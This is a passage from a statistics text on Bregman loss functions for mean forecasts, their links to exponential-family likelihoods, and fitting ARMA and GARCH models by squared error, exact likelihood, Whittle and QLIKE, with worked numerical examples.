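The loss $(y/f-1)^2$ comes closest to passing. Its ratio is negative but contains one factor of $y$, which weights each outcome in proportion to its size. The 6 therefore gets six times the weight it should relative to the 1. Gneiting gives the resulting best forecast as $E[Y^2]/E[Y]$, which here is $8/2=4$, twice the mean.

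For linex loss, the best forecast is $\frac{1}{a}\log E[e^{aY}]$. If the outcome is normally distributed, this equals the mean plus $a/2$ times the variance, so a higher variance raises the forecast even if the mean stays the same.

The failure of the squared log difference is one case of a general rule. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) shows that if the loss is the squared difference between both arguments after transforming them by an invertible function $g$, the best forecast is $g^{-1}(E[g(Y)])$, a quasi-arithmetic mean. With square roots, the best forecast in the example is 1.66.

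People often use the log version without noticing, because an ordinary regression for the logarithm of the outcome minimises it. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) includes such a regression among its models for insurance claims. The regression's exponentiated forecasts for new claims were too low by about 11,000 on average. Multiplying them by a correction factor reduced the average error to about 100.

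The phrase "for every permitted forecast" also matters. The generator $u^3$ has curvature weight $6u$, which is positive only for positive forecasts. *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) uses this generator on positive numbers, with the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally likely. In one dimension the expected loss is $45+2f^3-9f^2$. Among positive forecasts, its minimum is 18, at the mean of 3. But a forecast of $-3$ gives an expected loss of $-90$, so a computer search over all real numbers can return a meaningless forecast.

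A loss that exists only as computer code can be checked numerically by computing the expected loss over a fine grid of forecasts for the outcome that is 1 or 6, and finding where the minimum lies. If it is not at the mean, 2, the loss is not a member, or the programmer has swapped its arguments. A minimum at 2 is weaker evidence, since a loss outside the family can have its minimum at the mean of one distribution by chance, so the check is worth repeating with other values and probabilities.

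### Five members and their likelihoods

Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas list five Bregman losses, each of which matches the likelihood of a well-defined distribution. The last column gives the curvature weight, which follows from the generator.

| Likelihood | Range of $y$ | Generator $\varphi(u)$ | Loss $L(y,f)$ | $\varphi''(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (squared error) | all real numbers | $u^2$ | $(y-f)^2$ | $2$ |
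| NEF-GHS | all real numbers | $u\arctan u-\frac12\log(1+u^2)$ | $y(\arctan y-\arctan f)+\frac12\log\frac{1+f^2}{1+y^2}$ | $1/(1+f^2)$ |
| Gamma (QLIKE) | positive | $-\log u$ | $\frac{y}{f}-\log\frac{y}{f}-1$ | $1/f^2$ |
| Poisson | zero or positive | $u\log u-u$ | $y\log\frac{y}{f}-(y-f)$ | $1/f$ |
| Negative binomial | zero or positive | $u\log\frac{u}{1+u}-\log(1+u)$ | $y\log\frac{y}{f}+(1+y)\log\frac{1+f}{1+y}$ | $1/(f+f^2)$ |

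The gamma distribution includes the exponential and chi-square distributions as special cases. Econometricians use the gamma loss for variances and for the time between trades, and engineers use it to compare the spectra of signals, where it is called the Itakura–Saito distance. Statistical software often reports a "deviance" instead of a loss. For these distributions the deviance is a fixed multiple of the Bregman loss. For example, the gamma deviance is twice QLIKE.

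NEF-GHS stands for the natural exponential family of the generalised hyperbolic secant, a distribution on the whole real line that can be skewed and has fatter tails than the normal. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas know of few uses of it in time series work, but they point out the practical advantage that its loss has a finite mean as long as the outcome does, whereas squared error needs the outcome to have a finite variance. This is because the loss grows almost in proportion to the error when the error is large. With a forecast of 0, the loss is about 12.4 for an outcome of 10 and 27.4 for an outcome of 20, while squared error rises from 100 to 400. The best forecast under this loss is still the mean.

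The usual log loss for probability forecasts also belongs to the family. If $y$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, its mean is the probability of the event. For such $y$, the log loss $-y\log f-(1-y)\log(1-f)$ is the Bregman loss with generator $u\log u+(1-u)\log(1-u)$.

### From a likelihood to its loss

Each of these distributions belongs to an exponential family, meaning that one can write the probability (or density) of $y$ as

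$$p(y) = \exp\{\,y\kappa-\psi(\kappa)\,\}\;p_0(y).$$

The number $\kappa$ is the natural parameter, $p_0$ does not depend on it, and the convex function $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivative $\psi'(\kappa)$ is the mean, which corresponds to the forecast $f$, and the second derivative $\psi''(\kappa)$ is the variance.

The step from here to a Bregman loss goes through the convex conjugate of $\psi$, defined as

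$$\varphi(f)=\max_{\kappa}\,\{f\kappa-\psi(\kappa)\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\psi'(\kappa)=f$, so the maximum lies at the natural parameter whose distribution has mean $f$. At that point $\varphi(f)=f\kappa-\psi(\kappa)$. Differentiating this with respect to $f$, and remembering that $\kappa$ moves with $f$, gives $\varphi'(f)=\kappa$, because the other terms cancel. Now rewrite the exponent:

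$$y\kappa-\psi(\kappa) = \big[f\kappa-\psi(\kappa)\big]+(y-f)\kappa = \varphi(f)+\varphi'(f)(y-f).$$

This is the height, at the outcome, of the tangent to $\varphi$ at the forecast. The Bregman loss is the gap between the curve and that tangent, so the exponent equals $\varphi(y)-L(y,f)$, and

$$\log p(y) = -L(y,f)+\varphi(y)+\log p_0(y).$$

Only the first term on the right contains the forecast, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the total Bregman loss.

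Take the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as the number of insurance claims in a week. The probability of $y$ events when the mean is $f$ is

$$\frac{e^{-f}f^y}{y!}=\exp\{\,y\log f-f\,\}\,\frac{1}{y!}.$$

So $\kappa=\log f$, and since $f=e^{\kappa}$, $\psi(\kappa)=e^{\kappa}$. The conjugate is the largest value of $f\kappa-e^{\kappa}$ over $\kappa$, which occurs at $\kappa=\log f$ and equals $f\log f-f$. This is the generator in the table, and its loss is $y\log(y/f)-(y-f)$.

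For example, the log-probability of 6 events is $-1.83$ if the mean is 6 and $-4.42$ if the mean is 2. The drop of 2.59 matches the Poisson loss for a forecast of 2 and an outcome of 6, which is $6\log 3-4 \approx 2.59$. If no events occur, the term $y\log(y/f)$ is set to its limit, zero, and the loss is $f$.

The last column of the table also follows from the conjugate. The function $\varphi'$ is the inverse of $\psi'$, so $\varphi''(f)=1/\psi''(\kappa)$. The curvature weight is therefore one over the distribution's variance when its mean is $f$, and the loss gives less weight to errors where outcomes vary more. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the weight is $1/f$. The variance of a gamma variable is proportional to its squared mean, so the weight is proportional to $1/f^2$.

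Banerjee and colleagues prove that every regular exponential family (roughly, one whose natural parameter can range over an open set) has its own Bregman loss, and that no two families share one. But a Bregman loss has a matching exponential family only if its generator satisfies further conditions. The mean is still the best forecast under a Bregman loss that has no matching family.

### Two adjustable families

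Instead of picking a member from a list, a forecaster can use a formula with an adjustable constant. For quantities that can be positive or negative, Gneiting uses the generator $|u|^k$ with $k>1$, which gives

$$L(y,f) = |y|^k-|f|^k-k\,\operatorname{sgn}(f)\,|f|^{k-1}(y-f),$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(f)$ is the sign of $f$. Squared error is the case $k=2$. For positive quantities any $k$ will do, and a convenient scaling is

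$$L(y,f) = \frac{y^k-f^k}{k(k-1)}-\frac{f^{k-1}(y-f)}{k-1}\qquad (k\neq 0,1),$$

with QLIKE filling the gap at $k=0$ and the Poisson loss at $k=1$. Under this scaling the curvature weight is always $f^{k-2}$. Insurers use the same losses under the name Tweedie deviance, with a power $p$ that equals $2-k$.

The constant $k$ determines which forecast errors are penalized more. The table gives the extra expected loss from forecasting 1 or 3 when the mean is 2.

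| $k$ | Forecast of 1 | Forecast of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (QLIKE) | 0.307 | 0.072 |
| 1 (Poisson) | 0.386 | 0.189 |
| 2 (half of squared error) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Below 2, forecasts that are too low cost more, and above 2 the reverse holds.

Patton pairs this family with a second one for outcomes of either sign. Its generator is $2e^{au}/a^2$, for any $a$ other than zero, and the loss is

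$$L(y,f)=\frac{2}{a^2}\big(e^{ay}-e^{af}\big)-\frac{2}{a}\,e^{af}(y-f).$$

As $a$ approaches zero, this loss becomes squared error. Patton remarks that it resembles linex, since both have a linear and an exponential term, but that its best forecast is the mean. Multiplying linex by $2e^{af}/a^2$, which depends on the forecast, gives exactly this loss. The factor can reverse the asymmetry. With $a=1$ and an outcome of 2, the linex loss is 0.72 for a forecast of 1 and 0.37 for a forecast of 3, whereas the Bregman losses are 3.9 and 14.8.

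### Rankings and units of measurement

Units are often arbitrary. An analyst can record returns as decimals or as percentages, and the squared returns then differ by a factor of 10,000. The conditional mean has the smallest expected loss under any Bregman loss and in any units, but most comparisons in practice are between two imperfect forecasts, and the units can change which of them has the smaller expected loss.

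They do not matter if the loss is homogeneous, which means that multiplying outcome and forecast by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the loss by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. A change of units then scales every loss by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. In his volatility paper, Patton proves that, for positive quantities, the power family above contains every homogeneous Bregman loss. If $L(cy,cf)=c^kL(y,f)$, then comparing derivatives with respect to the forecast gives

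$$\varphi''(cf)=c^{\,k-2}\,\varphi''(f),$$

and only a power of $f$ satisfies this for every $c$.

When $k=0$, the loss does not change when the units change. Its curvature weight must be proportional to $1/f^2$, which makes it QLIKE. Any loss that depends only on the ratio $y/f$ has $k=0$, so QLIKE is the only Bregman loss of that kind. Similarly, squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference $y-f$.

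Patton also gives an example in which a change of units reverses a ranking. The true variance is always 1, one forecaster always predicts $1/3$, and the other always predicts $3/2$. Under the Bregman loss with curvature weight $\log(1+f)$, which is not homogeneous, the first forecaster's expected loss is lower by 0.0087. Changing the units so that the variance is 2 and the forecasts are $2/3$ and 3 makes the first forecaster's expected loss higher by 0.0061.

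The reversal comes from the shape of the weight. For small $f$, $\log(1+f)$ is close to $f$, as in the power family with $k=3$, which favours the low forecast here. For larger $f$ the weight grows more slowly and the loss behaves more like squared error, which favours the high forecast. The differences are small, and two forecasts far apart in quality would keep their order. Still, the choice of $a$ in the exponential family needs to take account of the units, because doubling every value is sure to preserve the ranking only if $a$ is also halved.

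### What other losses reward

Gneiting's GARCH simulation shows what happens when the loss and the target do not match. It compares a statistician, who forecasts the true conditional mean, an optimist, who always forecasts 5, and a pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored them with squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error $|y-f|/y$, and relative error $|y-f|/f$. The last row shows a forecaster who knows the process and gives the best forecast for each loss.

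| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best for each loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician does best only under squared error. Under each of the other losses, a forecaster who ignores the data does better, though the pessimist's advantage under absolute error is tiny.

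Absolute error again rewards forecasts near the median, while percentage error rewards low forecasts. Percentage error divides by the outcome, so when the outcome is close to zero, as squared returns often are, the loss is very large and roughly equal to the forecast divided by the outcome. The average losses are therefore almost proportional to the forecasts. The optimist's forecast of 5 is a hundred times the pessimist's 0.05, and the optimist's score is about a hundred times as high. A forecast of practically zero scores 1 every time, and no forecaster can do better on data like these.

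Relative error favors high forecasts. The loss from a forecast that is too high never exceeds 1, because the error is smaller than the forecast, while the loss from a forecast that is too low has no upper limit. The best forecast is the median of the outcomes when each is weighted by its size. This median is 2.366 times the conditional variance.

None of these three losses passes the derivative test. The ratio is $-1/|y-f|$ for absolute error, $-1/(y\,|y-f|)$ for percentage error and $-y/(f^2\,|y-f|)$ for relative error, so all three ratios still depend on the outcome. Squaring the percentage errors does not help either. Gneiting shows that multiplying squared error by a weight $w(y)$ moves its best forecast from the mean to $E[Y\,w(Y)]/E[w(Y)]$. Squared percentage error has $w(y)=1/y^2$, and in the example with outcomes 1 and 6 its best forecast is 1.03, just above the lower outcome. *Measures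 of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* contains a similar warning about weights that depend on the forecast.

The problem matters in practice because percentage errors are so common in business. In four surveys that Gneiting summarises, the share of respondents who used absolute percentage error was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. The share who used squared error never exceeded 27%. The name of a loss can also mislead. Patton notes that some authors use "mean absolute percentage error" for the version that divides by the forecast, which has the opposite bias, so it is safer to write out the formula and differentiate it.

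### When the real costs are not Bregman

A loss that fails the test may still describe exactly how much errors matter to the person who uses the forecast. Patton gives the example of the profit from using a volatility forecast to trade options. This is a sensible criterion, but the best forecast by it need not be the conditional variance. It makes no sense, though, to ask for the mean and then judge the forecast by such a criterion.

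Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a single maximum temperature without specifying the mean, the median or another quantity. A team then looked for a loss that suited the general public. It ruled out any loss that penalized warm and cold errors differently. It preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C. It also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because errors of 8°C and 9°C damage the Bureau's reputation about equally.

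Absolute error violates the first preference, with averages of 1 against 0.8, and squared error violates the second, with 40.5 against 40. The preferences depend only on the size of the errors, and squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends only on error size. The second preference therefore rules out the whole Bregman family, and with it the mean as the optimal forecast.

The Bureau chose Huber loss, which is half the squared error for misses of up to 3°C and grows linearly beyond that. It satisfies both preferences, with average losses of 0.5 against 1.5 and 11.25 against 13.5. Its best forecast lies between the median and the mean, at 1.75 in the example with outcomes 1 and 6. A forecaster who reported the mean would therefore score worse than necessary on the Bureau's own measure.

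Gneiting advises either telling forecasters in advance which loss will apply, or naming the target and then using a loss that is consistent for it. A user whose actual loss is not Bregman should tell forecasters that loss in advance, or work out the target it implies and ask for that instead of the mean.

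## Fitting an ARMA model with squared error

Fitting an ARMA model with squared error means choosing starting values, running the forecast recursion, adding up the squared errors, and adjusting the coefficients until the sum stops falling.

### The four steps on four observations

The ARMA(1,1) forecast follows the recursion

$$f_t = c + (\rho+\eta)\,y_{t-1} - \eta f_{t-1},$$

which needs a first forecast. One choice is the long-run mean of the series, $c/(1-\rho)$. Another is the conditional sum of squares, which Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, describe for models of any order. For an ARMA(1,1) it takes the first observation as given, sets that period's shock to zero, and counts errors only from the second period on. A third option appears in EViews' *Estimation Method Details*, the manual of a statistics package. The program runs the model backwards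 through the data to estimate the shock just before the sample begins.

Suppose the observations are 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the trial parameters are $c=0.5$, $\rho=0.6$ and $\eta=0.3$. The first forecast is the long-run mean, $0.5/0.4=1.25$. The second is $0.5+0.9\times 2-0.3\times 1.25=1.925$, and the later ones are calculated the same way. The table compares these forecasts with the ones for $\eta=0$.

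| $t$ | $y_t$ | Forecast, $\eta=0.3$ | Squared error | Forecast, $\eta=0$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.86 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.82 | 4.74 | 1.10 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | | 7.07 | | 4.75 |

The series goes down, up and down again, so a positive $\eta$ makes the forecasts worse. It adds 0.3 times each surprise to the next forecast, but the next value tends to move the other way. For example, the surprise of 2.18 in period 3 raises the fourth forecast from 2.30 to 2.95, further from the outcome of 2.

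A computer repeats this calculation for many values of the coefficients. Without a moving-average term no search is necessary, because the forecast $c+\rho y_{t-1}$ is linear in the coefficients and an ordinary regression on the previous value finds the minimum. Here the regression gives $c=3$ and $\rho=-0.5$, and the last three squared errors add up to 1.5. With a moving-average term, $f_t$ depends on $\eta$ directly and also through $f_{t-1}$, so there is no such formula. The search needs to know how the forecast responds to each coefficient, and this has its own recursion. For $\eta$ it is

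$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \eta} = (y_{t-1}-f_{t-1}) - \eta\,\frac{\partial f_{t-1}}{\partial \eta}.$$

The slope of the sum of squares with respect to a coefficient $\eta$ is $-2\sum_t (y_t-f_t)\,\partial f_t/\partial\eta$, and the program adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum until all such slopes are zero. The sum of squares can have several minima as a function of the coefficients, even though the expected loss has only one as a function of the forecast.

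The search also has to stay in the region where the recursion is stable. Four observations are far too few to fit three coefficients, and if the first forecast stays at 1.25, $c=3.5$, $\rho=-0.5$ and $\eta=-2$ predict the last three perfectly. But with $\eta=-2$, every error in a forecast doubles in the next one, so starting from 1.26 instead of 1.25 would put the tenth forecast off by more than 5. According to Wheeler and Ionides, the standard routines in R and Python use the conditional sum of squares to find a first guess, but start from zero if that guess lies outside the valid region.

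### The Gaussian likelihood in the mean

Another way to fit the model is to assume that the shocks are normally distributed with a constant variance $\sigma^2$ and to maximise the likelihood. Given the past, $y_t$ is then normal with mean $f_t$, and its log density is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y_t-f_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Adding up over $T$ periods gives

$$\ell(\theta,\sigma^2) = -\frac{T}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-f_t(\theta))^2.$$

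The first term does not contain $c$, $\rho$ or $\eta$. The second is the sum of squares times a negative number, so for any value of $\sigma^2$ the coefficients with the highest likelihood are those with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, the log-likelihood is higher at $\eta=0$ than at $\eta=0.3$, by 1.16 if $\sigma^2=1$ and by 0.58 if $\sigma^2=2$. One can therefore estimate the coefficients first and then estimate $\sigma^2$ as the average squared error.

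The usual ARMA likelihood is thus a Bregman loss with some constants attached, provided $\sigma^2$ is the same in every period. If the variance changes over time, as in a GARCH model, each squared error has its own divisor.

### Conditional and exact likelihood

The first forecast is less accurate than the later ones because it has no past observations to draw on. The sum of squares above ignores this, and so does the likelihood derived from it, which statisticians call the conditional likelihood. The exact Gaussian likelihood allows for it. Write $\sigma^2 v_t$ for the variance of the forecast error in period $t$ when the forecaster knows only the observations since period 1. The exact log-likelihood is

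$$-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \log v_t + \frac{(y_t-f_t)^2}{\sigma^2 v_t}\right].$$

For an ARMA(1,1) the factors are

$$v_1=\frac{1+2\rho\eta+\eta^2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad v_t = 1+\eta^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{v_{t-1}}\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.6$ and $\eta=0.3$, the first three values of $v_t$ are 2.27, 1.05 and 1.004, so nearly all the difference between the exact and conditional calculations lies in the first period. The forecasts also change a little. The conditional calculation counts the whole first forecast error of 0.75 as a shock, while the exact one counts only $0.75/2.27=0.33$, because the rest probably reflects the unseen history of the series. The Kalman filter computes $f_t$ and $v_t$ one observation at a time.

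The sum of the $\log v_t$ is called the log-determinant term because the matrix form of the likelihood contains the determinant of the covariance matrix of the whole sample (Subba Rao and Yang, 2020, *Reconciling the Gaussian and Whittle Likelihood*). For a purely autoregressive model, once the covariance matrix is divided by the shock variance, its determinant is the same for any long enough series (McLeod and Zhang, 2008, *Faster ARMA Maximum Likelihood Estimation*). With one lag the term is $-\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.45 at $\rho=0.6$ and 3.9 at $\rho=0.99$, so it penalises values of $\rho$ close to 1. The sum of squares grows with every new observation and the log-determinant does not, so the term can shift the estimate noticeably in a series of 20 observations but hardly at all in one of 2,000. EViews also offers generalised least squares, a compromise that keeps the weights $1/v_t$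 but drops the determinant.

The choice matters most for short series, for series with missing values, and when $\rho$ or $\eta$ is near 1 or $-1$. By default, R minimises the conditional sum of squares to get starting values and then maximises the exact likelihood. The R Project's help page *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series* describes the conditional method as provided "mainly for expositional purposes". In one of its examples, a seasonal model of monthly accidental deaths in the United States, the conditional fit drops the first 13 observations, and a note in the code recommends full maximum likelihood for so few years of data.

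A moving-average model with coefficient $\eta$ and one with $1/\eta$ imply the same variances and correlations once the shock variance is rescaled, so they have the same exact likelihood. The likelihood must therefore be flat at $\eta=1$ and $\eta=-1$, and when the true coefficient is close to one of these values, the maximum can fall exactly there. *Unit roots in moving averages beyond first order* (2012) calls this the pile-up effect. Because of it, an estimate of exactly 1 is weaker evidence than it seems that the true coefficient is 1. If the true coefficient is exactly 1 or $-1$ and the model includes an unknown mean, the probability that the estimate equals the true value exceeds 0.95.

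### Errors that are not Gaussian

The likelihood assumes normal shocks, but the fit does not need them. The coefficients affect only one part of the expected squared error, the squared distance between the forecast and the conditional mean. Any $\theta$ that reproduces the conditional mean in every period therefore minimises the expected sum of squares, whether the shocks are normal, uniform or badly skewed. The shocks need only a finite variance and a mean of zero given the past. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas prove, under their conditions, that even if no $\theta$ reproduces the conditional mean, the fitted forecasts approach the best that the recursion can achieve. Squared error also gives the most precise estimates among the Bregman losses in large samples when the variance is constant.

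Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation maximizes a Gaussian likelihood without assuming that the shocks are Gaussian. Lin, Li and Zhu (2026) apply it to several series at once in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation for scalable ARMA models*. They assume finite fourth moments and prove that, as the sample grows, the estimates approach the true values and the effect of the starting values disappears. In their setting, quasi-maximum likelihood is more precise than least squares because it uses the correlations between the shocks to different series. A single series has no such correlations, so if its variance is constant, the two methods give the same coefficients.

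Unlike squared error, absolute error targets the median. Alquier, Li and Wintenberger (2012), in *Prediction of time series by statistical learning*, compared fits by absolute error, by squared error and by Gaussian quasi-likelihood as computed in R. They simulated two processes, $X_t=0.5X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ and $X_t=0.5\sin(X_{t-1})+\varepsilon_t$, with normal or uniform shocks of variance about 0.16. In each of 100 repetitions they predicted the last value from the ones before it. The table gives the average squared prediction errors.

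| $n$ | Process | Shocks | Absolute error | Squared error | Quasi-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Linear | Normal | 0.1436 | 0.1445 | 0.1469 |
| 100 | Linear | Uniform | 0.1594 | 0.1591 | 0.1628 |
| 100 | Sine | Normal | 0.1770 | 0.1699 | 0.1728 |
| 100 | Sine | Uniform | 0.1520 | 0.1528 | 0.1565 |
| 1000 | Linear | Normal | 0.1336 | 0.1343 | 0.1345 |
| 1000 | Linear | Uniform | 0.1718 | 0.1729 | 0.1732 |
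| 1000 | Sine | Normal | 0.1612 | 0.1610 | 0.1613 |
| 1000 | Sine | Uniform | 0.1696 | 0.1687 | 0.1691 |

Absolute error comes first in four rows and squared error in the other four, and Alquier and colleagues call the differences too small to be significant. No forecaster's expected squared error can be lower than the variance of the shocks, so the scores well below 0.16 are due to luck. The squared prediction errors had a standard deviation of about 0.14 across the repetitions, so each average is uncertain by about 0.014, twice the largest gap in any row. The gap between squared error and quasi-likelihood shrinks from about 0.003 at $n=100$ to 0.0003 at $n=1000$, as expected if the two differ mainly in how they handle the start of the series.

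Absolute error does as well as the others because normal and uniform shocks are both symmetric, so all three fits have the same target. The sine process is only a mild test of fitting a wrong model, since $\sin x$ is close to $x$ for the small values that occur here.

Squared error and absolute error would give different fits if the shocks were skewed. Suppose the shock is $-1$ with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 0 and its median is $-1$. With a large sample, the absolute-error fit has the same $\rho$ and $\eta$ as the squared-error fit but a lower constant, which lowers every forecast by 1. With $c=0.5$ and $\eta=0.3$, the constant in the absolute-error fit would be $-0.8$. The expected squared error would rise from 4, the variance of the shock, to 5.

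### The same model in the frequency domain

ARMA models also meet the Bregman family by a second route, which leads to QLIKE. One can describe a series by how much of its variation comes from slow waves and how much from fast ones. The periodogram measures this in the data. At frequency $\omega$ it is

$$I(\omega) = \frac1T\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)\,e^{it\omega}\Big|^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the sample mean. At the frequencies $\omega_k=2\pi k/T$, for $k=1,\dots,T$, its values add up to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The model's counterpart is its spectral density, which for an ARMA(1,1) is

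$$g(\omega) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\eta^2+2\eta\cos\omega}{1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos\omega}.$$

The statistician Peter Whittle proposed an approximation to the Gaussian likelihood in the early 1950s that compares the two. The Whittle estimate minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[\log g(\omega_k)+\frac{I(\omega_k)}{g(\omega_k)}\right].$$

The Whittle sum is the GARCH expression with the periodogram as the outcome and the spectral density as the forecast. Apart from terms that do not depend on the model, it is therefore QLIKE, which engineers call the Itakura–Saito distance, averaged over frequencies. It gives every frequency the same weight, and *A Spectral Estimation Framework for Phase Retrieval via Bregman Divergence Minimization* (2020) notes that engineers usually do the same.

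QLIKE is the natural loss here because in a long series the periodogram at each frequency is roughly exponential with mean $g(\omega)$, and the exponential is a gamma distribution. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025) stresses that this large-sample argument does not require the series to be Gaussian.

The four observations show how the two routes are related. Their deviations from the mean of 2 are 0, $-1$, 1 and 0. The table compares two values of $\rho$, with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0$.

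| Frequency | $I$ | $g$, $\rho=0.6$ | $I/g$ | $g$, $\rho=-0.5$ | $I/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| $\pi$ | 1 | 0.39 | 2.56 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| $3\pi/2$ | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Sum | 2 | | 3.92 | | 1.50 |

The periodogram is highest at $\pi$, the frequency of the fastest wave, because the series zigzags. With $\rho=0.6$, the model puts most of the variation at frequency 0 (which stands for $2\pi$, the same wave), so it fits badly.

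The sums in the last row, 3.92 and 1.50, are exactly the sums of squared forecast errors from the recursion with a long-run mean of 2 and the same $\rho$. Apart from effects at the two ends of the series, $\sigma^2 I/g$ is the periodogram of the forecast errors, so its values add up to their sum of squares. The average of $\log g$ approaches $\log\sigma^2$ as the series gets longer, whatever $\rho$ and $\eta$ are. In a long series the Whittle expression is therefore close to

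$$\log\sigma^2+\frac{1}{T\sigma^2}\sum_t(y_t-f_t)^2,$$

which is the Gaussian log-likelihood multiplied by $-2/T$, without its constant. Squared error over time and QLIKE over frequencies lead to nearly the same coefficients.

In the example the match is exact only because the first and last observations equal the mean. The frequency calculation treats the first observation as if it followed the last. For a model with one autoregressive lag, Subba Rao and Yang show that this changes the quadratic part of the likelihood by an amount that depends only on $\rho$ and the two end observations. In their simulations with 20 observations, the Whittle estimate of $\rho$ is more biased than the Gaussian one, and the difference grows as $\rho$ approaches 1 or $-1$. The two estimates converge as the series gets longer, even when the model is wrong. *Issues in the Estimation of Mis-Specified Models of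 Fractionally Integrated Processes* (2014) proves for a wider class of models with very persistent dependence that the Whittle, exact and conditional estimates approach the same value.

### Signs of a bad fit

If the coefficients change when the search begins somewhere else, at least one of the searches stopped at a local minimum. McLeod and Zhang found it convenient to start from zero and reported that convergence was rarely an issue. But a search can converge without reaching the highest likelihood. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 series of 50 to 1,000 observations from models with one to three autoregressive lags and one to three moving-average lags, and fitted the correct model to each. R's standard routine missed the highest likelihood in at least 20.8% of the series, and in 55.1% of those with 50 observations and three lags of each kind. When it missed, the median shortfall was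 0.66 units of log-likelihood, enough to change the result of some significance tests. They propose repeating the search from random starting points and keeping the best result, which took 0.6 seconds on average.

Comparing models of different sizes is a quick check for the same problem. A larger model that contains a smaller one can never fit worse, so a lower maximum for the larger model shows that its search failed. Wheeler and Ionides fitted all models with up to three lags of each kind to their simulated series, and 45.6% of the resulting sets of models contained such a contradiction. In short series, it is also worth refitting with a different first forecast to see whether the coefficients change.

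Another warning sign is that $\rho$ and $\eta$ nearly cancel. If $\eta=-\rho$, the recursion becomes $f_t=c+\rho f_{t-1}$, and a forecast that starts at the long-run mean stays there. From that start, the pairs $(0.3,-0.3)$ and $(0.8,-0.8)$ give identical forecasts once $c$ is adjusted, so they fit the data equally well. In a simulation in *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal ARMA Models* (2026), the two coefficients nearly cancelled for part of the sample. The central estimates stayed close to the true values, but the intervals around them were wide and the fitting algorithm converged poorly.

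Larger models can hide the problem. Wheeler and Ionides give the example

$$y_t=\tfrac13y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+\tfrac23\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Subtracting half of the same equation for the previous period gives

$$y_t=\tfrac56y_{t-1}-\tfrac16y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t+\tfrac16\varepsilon_{t-1}-\tfrac13\varepsilon_{t-2},$$

which looks like a richer model but describes the same series. Any other fraction would have done as well as one half.

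Wheeler and Ionides found a near-cancellation in real data, the depth of Lake Michigan-Huron from 1860 to 2014. A standard selection criterion led to a model with two autoregressive lags and a moving-average coefficient of 1.000, with a reported standard error of 0.024. The moving-average term almost cancels against part of the autoregression, leaving roughly a one-lag model with $\rho=0.86$, although the small standard error seems to leave no doubt that the term belongs there. A more reliable confidence interval, based on how fast the likelihood falls as the coefficient moves away from its estimate, included zero. They also often got moving-average estimates near 1 when they simulated series from a one-lag model.

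Finally, a few outliers can dominate the sum of squared errors. In the four-observation example, the third period contributes 4.74 of the 7.07. One can calculate what share the largest few squared errors make up, then refit without those periods to see how far the coefficients move. Large errors may be genuine, however, and dropping them permanently would change the mean that the model is meant to forecast. If they come in runs, the variance is probably changing over time, which an ARMA model with constant variance does not capture.

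## Fitting a GARCH model with the QLIKE loss

The Gaussian likelihood, which gave squared error for the ARMA model, gives QLIKE for the GARCH model. In the ARMA model, the mean of the normal distribution changes from one period to the next and its variance stays constant. The GARCH model instead has a mean of zero and a changing variance, so its forecast is a variance, which we compare with the squared return.

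### From the normal density to QLIKE

Given the past, the return $r$ is normal with mean zero and variance $f$. Its negative log density is

$$-\log p(r) = \tfrac12\Big[\log 2\pi + \log f + \frac{r^2}{f}\Big].$$

The term $\log\sigma^2$ was constant in the ARMA case and dropped out of the fit, but $\log f$ depends on the GARCH coefficients and must be kept. Minimizing $r^2/f$ alone would lead to forecasting an enormous variance every day. Adding $\log f$ makes $f=r^2$ the best forecast for a single known return.

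The sum $\log f+r^2/f$ is, as before, QLIKE for the squared return plus $\log r^2+1$. Therefore

$$-\log p(r) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{QLIKE}(r^2,f) + \log r^2 + 1 + \log 2\pi\big].$$

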